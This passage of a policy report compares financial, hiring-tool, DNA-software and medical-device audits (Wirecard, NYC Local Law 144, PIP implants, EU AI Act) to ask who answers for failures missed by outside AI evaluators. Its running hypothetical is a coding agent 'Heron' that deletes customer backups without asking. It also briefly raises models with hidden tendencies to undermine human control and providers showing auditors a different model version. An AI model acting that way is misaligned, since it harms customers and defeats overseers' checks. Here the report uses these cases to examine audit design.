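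The fine was less than 0.03% of the missing money, so the ban probably hurt more. Seven other auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. Losing a licence is serious, but there was no finding on what each of them had done. Any system that holds people to account only as members of a profession has this weakness, and AI evaluators lack even a system of that kind.

Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021 abolished the two-tier system from 2022 and made BaFin alone responsible for examining accounts, with powers to question outsiders and search premises. The act also required listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years and limited the consulting work that auditors may do for them. It raised the liability cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed the cap for gross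 negligence. Losing one reviewer to end the argument over who was responsible was a reasonable trade, since the panel and BaFin had depended so heavily on each other.

Investors who lost money have had less success. An auditor's contract is with the company, so German law generally requires shareholders to show that the auditor harmed them intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk of harm. According to The Irish Times, the oversight body did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, so its ruling did not settle whether EY had the intent that shareholders generally must prove.

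In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ended the model case against EY, a proceeding meant to settle questions common to many investors' claims. Schebitz (2026), in *Wirecard*, explains that claims against an auditor fall outside the old law on model cases. The court upheld a February 2025 decision that had already lowered the hopes of thousands of shareholders, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Investors' lawyers still welcomed the ruling because they want to resume paused individual lawsuits, as *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports. The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether EY must pay. The criminal trial in Munich has lasted four years, and the verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

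### When several firms audit one company

EY alone signed the opinion on Wirecard's accounts. But a company with subsidiaries in thirty countries may need many audit firms, and readers of its accounts need to know which firm to hold responsible.

Under International Standard on Auditing 600, the lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit. It decides what work each part of the company needs, instructs the other firms and checks what they did. Its opinion doesn't normally mention those firms, and if the law requires it to, the opinion must also say that this doesn't reduce the lead auditor's responsibility. If the lead auditor can't get enough evidence about an important part of the company, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. It can't excuse itself by saying that another firm missed the problem, so it has a strong reason to check that firm's work.

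American rules also allow a lead auditor to divide the responsibility openly. Under the standard AS 1206, the lead auditor can state in its report that another firm audited part of the company, and it must say how large that part is, for example 20% of the assets. The other firm is then responsible for that part, and the lead auditor for everything else. The company must also file the other firm's report, so readers have to judge two firms instead of one.

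France requires any company that publishes accounts for a whole group to have two independent audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign a single report, in which they must disclose any disagreement. In principle, each firm can catch the other's mistakes. But *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014), a theoretical study, warns that a large firm and a small one may produce weaker evidence together than a large firm would alone, because each can leave work to the other. It also warns that a company can play one firm off against the other. Denmark dropped its requirement for joint audits of listed companies in 2005.

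Suppose one firm tests Heron's model and another tests the software that carries out its commands. The model sometimes issues commands to delete backups, and the software deletes them without asking the customer. Each behavior might look tolerable alone, so each firm might approve its own part. A lead auditor would have to answer for the combination. If responsibility were openly divided, the lead auditor would still answer for the combination, because nobody else had taken responsibility for it. In a joint audit, both firms would answer for it.

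The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have no lead auditor. A statement on the American model could list which parts of the system each evaluator covered and which parts none did. It would take little work to produce and would at least make the gaps public.

### A loss of 100 million

Suppose two audit firms carelessly approve false accounts, and investors lose €100 million. A court finds the first firm 70% at fault and the second 30%. If both can pay, the first ends up paying €70 million and the second €30 million. If the first is bankrupt and can pay nothing, the amount the second must pay depends on the liability rule.

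| Rule | Second firm pays | Investors still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | €100 million | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | €30 million | €70 million |

Joint and several liability lets the investors collect the whole amount from either firm. If the second firm pays it all, it can try to recover €70 million from the first, but it will get only €7 million if the first firm's creditors receive ten cents on the euro. Under proportionate liability, each firm pays for its own share of the fault, and the investors bear the risk that one of the firms is bankrupt.

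American securities law has a compromise for defendants who did not knowingly break the law. Each normally pays only its own share, but if another defendant can't pay, it may have to pay up to 50% more than that share. In this example the second firm would pay at most €45 million. Small investors who lost a large part of their wealth can still collect everything.

The investors were not at fault, and they had no say in which firms worked together. The second firm could have refused an unreliable partner, checked its work or insisted that it carry insurance, and joint and several liability gives it a reason to do so. It still seems unfair to make a firm pay €100 million when it was 30% at fault. The rule also gives careful firms a reason to stay out of the business, which matters a great deal when there are already few firms.

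### Changing who pays

Wirecard paid its own auditor, EY, as companies usually do. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. The state required some industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how they worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

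Those plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the results, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The same auditors reported more honestly for plants under the new system than for plants still under the old one, so lack of skill does not explain the false reports. Plants under the new system also polluted about 0.2 standard deviations less, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

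The Gujarat researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much was due to the random choice of auditor, the central payment or the repeated measurements. A developer might copy only the cheapest part, for example by paying into a common fund while still choosing its own evaluator, but the experiment isn't evidence that this would work.

### What AI auditing could borrow

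Brundage and colleagues draw on finance in their proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. They also want long waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and rules that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

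They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matched the best practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the companies told them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

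Wirecard shows why such a scale would be useful. Investors couldn't tell from EY's opinions whether EY had asked the bank or accepted a trustee's letter. With a published level, readers would know how far an auditor had relied on the company's word, though they might mistake a level 1 audit for a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For Heron, a report on a three-week-old snapshot would lapse when the developer changed the model.

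Their proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. For AI, a nonprofit body would set the standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Germany already had a body that oversaw auditors, but it did not sanction EY until almost three years after Wirecard collapsed. An AI version would have to inspect audits before anything went wrong, and be free to warn regulators about an auditor's poor work in time for them to act.

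Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol borrows the practice of having a named human sign the opinion. This makes it harder for everyone involved to say that somebody else was in charge. But the signature provides little assurance if AI agents did most of the testing and the signatory read only their summary. The signatory needs time to check the evidence, the power to refuse to sign, and a duty to answer questions afterwards. Without these, the signatory will take the blame for others' decisions.

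Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice. This would address a mistake similar to BaFin's. A volunteer who finds a way to make Heron delete files may look like an attacker, just as BaFin suspected a journalist who wrote that Wirecard's profits were false of taking part in an attack on the company's shares.

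They also suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract work or form a consortium, and that the "ecosystem" of auditors should make sure everything is covered. On Collins's account, an ecosystem can't have a duty, because it has no way to make decisions. If five firms form a consortium to audit Heron, one of them should have to answer for the whole audit, or all five should have to sign it.

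### Audits of whole systems

Few published AI audits come close to this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system works with its users and other systems. Aircraft makers have had such audits since the 1960s. There, an independent outside auditor follows a set standard and tests the whole system for faults that only the whole system can have.

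Most of the 58 documents describe no independent outside auditor, and nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents use more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities, so two systems that "passed" may have passed different tests. Some claim to audit a system but measure only the model. For example, one audit of skin cancer detection software reported how accurate the models were, which doesn't show how well the software works in a clinic.

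About two-thirds of the documents describe several parties sharing the audit, with an average of three roles. Davis and colleagues found that it is usually unclear who leads such an audit and who is responsible for the result. Only 6.9% assess whether anyone has clear authority over decisions about the system.

These figures describe what people had written, not what companies now do. The search ended in November 2024, before the evaluators moved into OpenAI and Anthropic, and about two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit instead of applying an existing method. But a proposal is the easiest place to say who would be responsible, because the writer doesn't need a company's agreement. If most proposals leave this out, audits based on them may too.

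### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules set before the audit, and can say in euros how large an error must be to matter. EY set that threshold at €20 million for Wirecard's 2018 accounts. AI has no settled standard and no common unit for faults. If Heron deletes a backup once in 10,000 tasks, one auditor might call it a minor defect and another a reason to stop the launch, and neither would be breaking a rule. It would then be hard to blame whichever auditor turned out to be wrong.

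Even in finance, a threshold can lead people to overlook a warning sign. The panel thought the suspect contracts in Singapore, worth €37 million over several years, were too small to matter to a company reporting €2 billion in annual revenue. But a forged contract is also evidence about the people who forged it or failed to stop it. A rare fault in an AI model may likewise indicate a more general problem, so an AI standard with a similar threshold would need an exception for signs of deception.

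The repeated measurements in Gujarat worked because a technician could return to the same chimney. Someone could similarly check an AI evaluator by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the evaluator finds. That would help less with the problem Cotra raised of confirming that a model has no hidden tendency to undermine human control.

Finance also has enough audit firms to allow some choice, even though four dominate. Germany could bar EY from new clients for two years because other firms could take the work. If a regulator barred METR, Anthropic and OpenAI would both lose an evaluator that few others could replace. Random assignment has the same problem. Drawing lots among three or four firms does little to separate an auditor from a company, and the chosen firm may lack the right expertise. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing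 quality, which will be difficult because the developers hire from the same small group of experts.

AI failures also differ from accounting frauds in who can pay. After an accounting fraud, the company is often bankrupt and its auditor may be the only party with money left, so investors have a strong interest in making the auditor liable. A leading AI developer is likely to be far richer than a nonprofit evaluator. If Heron's customers lost €100 million, joint and several liability would let them collect all of it from the developer, so they would hardly need the evaluator's share. But paying even a small part of the loss could bankrupt the evaluator. A better rule might make evaluators pay for their own carelessness, up to an amount they can insure, and leave the rest with the developer.

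Insurers and courts would still need to know what a careful evaluator does. A standard that covers everything an AI company might get wrong could take many years to write, but a regulator could write a narrow one sooner. It could start by requiring auditors to confirm that a monitor covers every place where a company runs its agents. If an auditor got that wrong, it would be clear what it should have checked.

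## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to give candidates a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

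Suppose two employers use the same program to score résumés, and it would give an applicant the same score at both. The first employer gives the score half the weight in its decision and splits the rest between an interview and references, so the law requires an audit. The second gives the score and the interview equal weight, so the law doesn't apply.

### What an audit has to calculate

An auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.75 and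 keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In one of DCWP's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants 0.65, but Asian women have only 0.33. Since figures for very small groups are unreliable, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

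If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so their ratio is 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. The auditor could do every required calculation correctly and miss this.

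The required calculations do not cover age. Yet the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also state when it began using the tool and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

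### The vendor has the code, the employer has the duty

DCWP explains how the law divides these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions.

| Party | Duty under Local Law 144 | Left to its discretion or to others |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | None | Whether to arrange an audit of its own tool |
| Auditor | Be independent and calculate the required ratios | How to examine the tool and interpret the results |
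| Employer | Get a yearly audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | Whether its tool falls under the law, and what to do about a bad result |
| DCWP | Enforce the rules on audits, publication and notice | Discrimination claims, which it refers to the city's Commission on Human Rights |

Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. However, the vendor usually trained the model and maintains it, and neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the training data or the model's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor, which is best able to find and repair a fault, therefore has no duty under this law to do either.

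New York City's rule bars anyone who helped develop, distribute or use a tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either, but the rule doesn't stop the auditor from taking a job with the vendor afterwards. The employer hires the auditor, much as Wirecard hired EY, and the auditor doesn't need the city's approval.

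### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that it gives the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Another may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company has enough information to tell whether it is complying. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26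 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The missing reports may also be worse than the published ones. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many hiring tools, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

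Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in court. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer might prefer to risk the fine, especially if it expects nobody to check.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits that were public by early November 2024. That is still few for a city with so many employers, but nobody knows how many there should be.

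### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement up to June of that year. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, advises employers on such audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

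The 17 were only potential violations, and a full investigation might have cleared some of the companies. But all 32 companies DCWP checked were on lists of employers known to have published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that hadn't published one.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the agency had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP later said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Because most of the test calls never reached DCWP, the lack of complaints was weak evidence that violations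 were rare. Applicants who never receive a notice also may not know they have anything to complain about.

Mayuga also testified that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. This shifts some of the blame to the city government that gave it the job. But DCWP did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to help, when judging potential violations. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could look for violations on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint.

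### What the city has changed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some of them.

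By August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed three grounds for complaint and linked to an online form, but it still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no new rules for hiring tools. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still left open whether DCWP would carry out the recommendations.

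DCWP has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and generally enforces the law more aggressively, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If some of those staff check hiring tools, DCWP should find more employers who break the rules. It would still miss the all-male interview list, because that employer's audit would be correct.

### DNA software that passed

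Crime laboratories have a similar problem with software that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, such as that the mixture contains the suspect's DNA or that it contains a stranger's. A laboratory must test how well the software works before using it on real cases, and a 2020 American standard, ASB 018, sets out what these tests should include.

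Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five audits of the program STRmix by four laboratories. All five could be read as meeting the standard, yet they left important questions untested.

An analyst using the software has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the result wrong. Two of the audits gave the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case doesn't have. In one of the audits that used analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. ASB 018 requires laboratories to address accuracy and to evaluate what users enter, but in separate clauses, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how often users' mistakes lead to wrong answers.

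The audits were also supposed to establish which kinds of sample the software could not handle reliably, but none of them used the errors they found to set such a limit. The Maryland State Police found that the software wrongly excluded people in up to 16% of tests and concluded that it had performed "as expected". The standard does not require laboratories to decide in advance what error rate would be too high.

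Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as possible, so a strict inspector might have failed some of these audits. The study shows that laboratories could meet ASB 018 without improving their testing. It doesn't show that the standard made anyone's testing worse, because only one laboratory claimed to comply with it and three of the audits were older than the standard. In at least one case, a federal court counted compliance as a reason to let a jury hear the software's results.

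### Breaking a rule and following a bad one

An auditor in New York who miscalculates a ratio or owns shares in the vendor breaks a rule. DCWP can find the violation by comparing the audit with the rule, and the auditor is clearly at fault. But an auditor who calculates every ratio correctly and misses a tool's bias against older applicants breaks no rule. Hiring more auditors wouldn't help if they all did only the required calculations. They would all miss the bias because of the same gap in the rule, which makes this a common-cause failure, and much of the responsibility moves to the people who wrote the rule and could change it.

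Following the rule does not completely excuse an auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes its calculations as a minimum and allows auditors to add to them. An auditor that notices a tool has rejected every applicant over 50 and leaves this out of the report can't claim it didn't know, whether or not it is legally liable. An auditor that never received the applicants' ages is much less to blame, but it should say prominently that it did not test for age bias. An employer that knows age bias was not tested and still advertises its software as "independently audited for bias" is more at fault than the auditor.

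Jin and colleagues recommend that the writers of a standard work out the least an auditor could do and still comply. Suppose a standard for coding agents like Heron required auditors to "consider" destructive actions. An auditor could comply by writing one paragraph about them. If the standard instead required auditors to run the agent for eight hours on a nearly full disk and count the customer's files before and after, an auditor who complied would have a good chance of catching the deleted backups. But auditors might then run only that test and miss an agent that emails the backups to a stranger.

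Unlike New York City, Connecticut will not require bias audits of hiring tools. Under its law, which takes effect in October 2027, courts may consider an employer's own testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to Cunningham and Witt. That gives employers a reason to test for whatever bias their tool is likely to have, including bias that no official list mentions. But employers may also choose not to test at all, and applicants would have no published audit to check.

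## When a certifier misses the fault: the PIP breast implants and the EU AI Act

New York City can fine an employer under Local Law 144, but the law gives a rejected applicant no claim against an auditor who carelessly missed a tool's bias. European courts have spent more than a decade on similar claims against a certifier, brought by women who received breast implants from PIP, a manufacturer it had certified. The EU AI Act relies on the same kind of certifier, called a notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays.

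### Thirteen visits and no fault found

The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, and later examined the design file, but it never tested the implants themselves. Its certificates let PIP put the CE mark on the implants and sell them across the EU.

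The approved design used a medical gel called Nusil. From October 2002, PIP secretly filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Before each announced audit, its staff switched back to the approved process and hid every trace of the other one, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. They did the same before inspections by the French authorities. The certifier and the regulator therefore shared a weakness, because both inspected a factory that PIP had prepared for them.

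TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The French health agency discovered the gel in March 2010, after the implants had ruptured unusually often. By then PIP had sold almost a million implants, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims.

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection. Its insurance paid no more than €3 million, or about €460 for each victim who claimed, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women then sought compensation from the reviewers, who could still pay.

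### A duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU's highest court what a notified body must do.

In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier, or "notified body", has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. EU law at the time said only that it "may" visit unannounced. But the court held that when there are signs that a device may break the rules, the certifier must take every step needed to find out. Its duty to withdraw or restrict a certificate that a product no longer deserves would have no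 effect if it could ignore evidence of a problem.

The court also ruled that certifiers are there to protect patients. That did not give patients a right to compensation, because the EU directive on medical devices had no rule on compensation. The directive required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but the court found that this did not create such a right either. Each country's own law decides whether a careless certifier has to pay.

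The Schmitt ruling clearly separates duty from liability, but it is less clear about how a certifier comes across the evidence that triggers its duty. A certifier that reads few records will see few warning signs, so it will seldom have to do more.

### German and French courts

The Bundesgerichtshof then dismissed Schmitt's appeal in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). In 2020 it considered a claim by a health insurer that had paid €50,287 for operations on 26 women. It decided that patients had no rights under the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get its product onto the market. But it also held that German law on medical devices is meant to protect patients and that certifiers share in this protective role. A patient could therefore sue a certifier for breaking its legal duties even without a contract. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case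 back to a court in Nuremberg for a new hearing.

Even so, claimants in Germany have won nothing, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). It reports that German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions and that the last pending case ended in 2023. It also says these courts unanimously found that the company had fulfilled its duties, which is an overstatement. The Nuremberg court first dismissed the health insurer's claim without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had breached any duty, because it thought the company owed the patients none. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision.

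French courts reached the opposite result. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first French appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland responsible. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the appeal court's finding of fault in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023).

The decisive evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP had deleted the records of its cheap gel purchases but had not falsified those for Nusil. In 2004 it bought no Nusil, yet made about 20,000 implants. The courts called this an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. That visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the cheap gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked the only approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

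TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products and an auditor would have had to pick out one gel and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also argued that nothing had prompted it to look, since until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies'. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the ruptures should have alerted it. The argument about the difficulty of the comparison is weaker, because stocks could not explain a whole year without purchases when purchases had already collapsed in 2002.

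German and French courts also worked from different facts. In the Schmitt case, the German courts understood that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. In France, its auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and the courts found that they had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. On the French facts, then, the auditors had the warning sign in front of them. It seems strange that never having looked is the better defence under the Schmitt ruling.

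The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for certified implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and told an appeal court in Lyon to reconsider. By the same reasoning, an evaluator of Heron that missed the deleted backups in June might be responsible for what customers lost after June, but not for what they had lost in March.

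Compensation per person has been modest. A French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each in February 2023, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that another ruling, in January 2024, awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain. Whether a woman received anything depended largely on which country's courts heard her claim.

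The scandal also led the EU to require, in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, that notified bodies make an unannounced visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years. The European Commission now wants to drop most of these visits, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband represents the TÜV companies, which earn money from such visits, but the PIP case is a good reason to keep them.

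### Which AI systems need a certifier

Most high-risk AI systems will never meet a notified body. The AI Act divides the work as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it before it goes on sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that don't fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services |
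| Systems for other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, like some medical software | Whoever must check that product under its own law, often a notified body |

In the EU, a provider of hiring software will therefore check its own work, whereas New York City requires an independent audit. The EU provider has to check far more than impact ratios, including its data, documentation and human oversight arrangements, but no outsider has to confirm the result before the software goes on sale. If the software turns out to be biased, no certifier will share the blame.

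These rules are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. AI in medical devices may get further exemptions, which TÜV-Verband warns could create new risks for patients.

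A notified body under the AI Act has better access than TÜV Rheinland had. It can see the training data, run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it and, as a last resort, examine the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend or withdraw the certificate, taking account of proportionality. The Court of Justice derived the duty to be alert from a nearly identical provision, so a court would probably find the same duty here, though none has yet had to decide. The Act's procedure provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones.

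A provider could hide a faulty system more easily than PIP hid its gel, by giving auditors one version of a model and customers another. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison that TÜV Rheinland failed to make. If a company's safety classifier screened eight million requests in a month and the model answered ten million, two million reached the model without being screened. The auditor can make this comparison without understanding the model, as long as the two figures come from separate records.

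The AI Act is stricter about subcontracting than the practice at PIP suggests. TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company of the notified body, did much of the auditing there and argued that only the notified body could be responsible. The Cour de cassation disagreed and held both companies at fault. Under the AI Act, a notified body is fully responsible for what its subcontractors do and needs the provider's consent to use them. The Act doesn't cover whether an injured person can also sue the subcontractor, so that too depends on national law.

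Notified bodies must have liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the checking itself. Schmitt lost on a very similar clause. Insurance provides the money if a court orders a certifier to pay, but a person harmed by a certified AI system could still win in France and lose in Germany.

The Act does more than the old directive to stop a provider from trying one notified body after another until one approves its system. A notified body must tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws an approval, and must share relevant information about negative results with those that assess the same types of system. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable duty to one another.

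### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Heron is a coding agent, which is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so it needs no certifier. Its underlying model is covered by the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025.

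Developers who sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. If they found none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Signatories must also give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there are none.

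After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It also promises not to take legal action against them for good-faith testing, and it normally can't make them delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators from the developer, but not from a customer who relied on a careless report.

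The developer remains accountable throughout, and a clean report doesn't transfer any of the developer's duties. The AI Office can fine the developer but not the evaluator. This makes accountability simple, but it also leaves careless evaluators unpunished. If an evaluator skips half its tests, the AI Office can ask the developer why it hired that evaluator, but can't penalize the evaluator.

### Several companies liable for one defect

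The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that someone had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. This presumption might have helped people suing a careless certifier, because their hardest step is often proving that a careful check would have prevented the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

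The new Product Liability Directive remains in place. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If two companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

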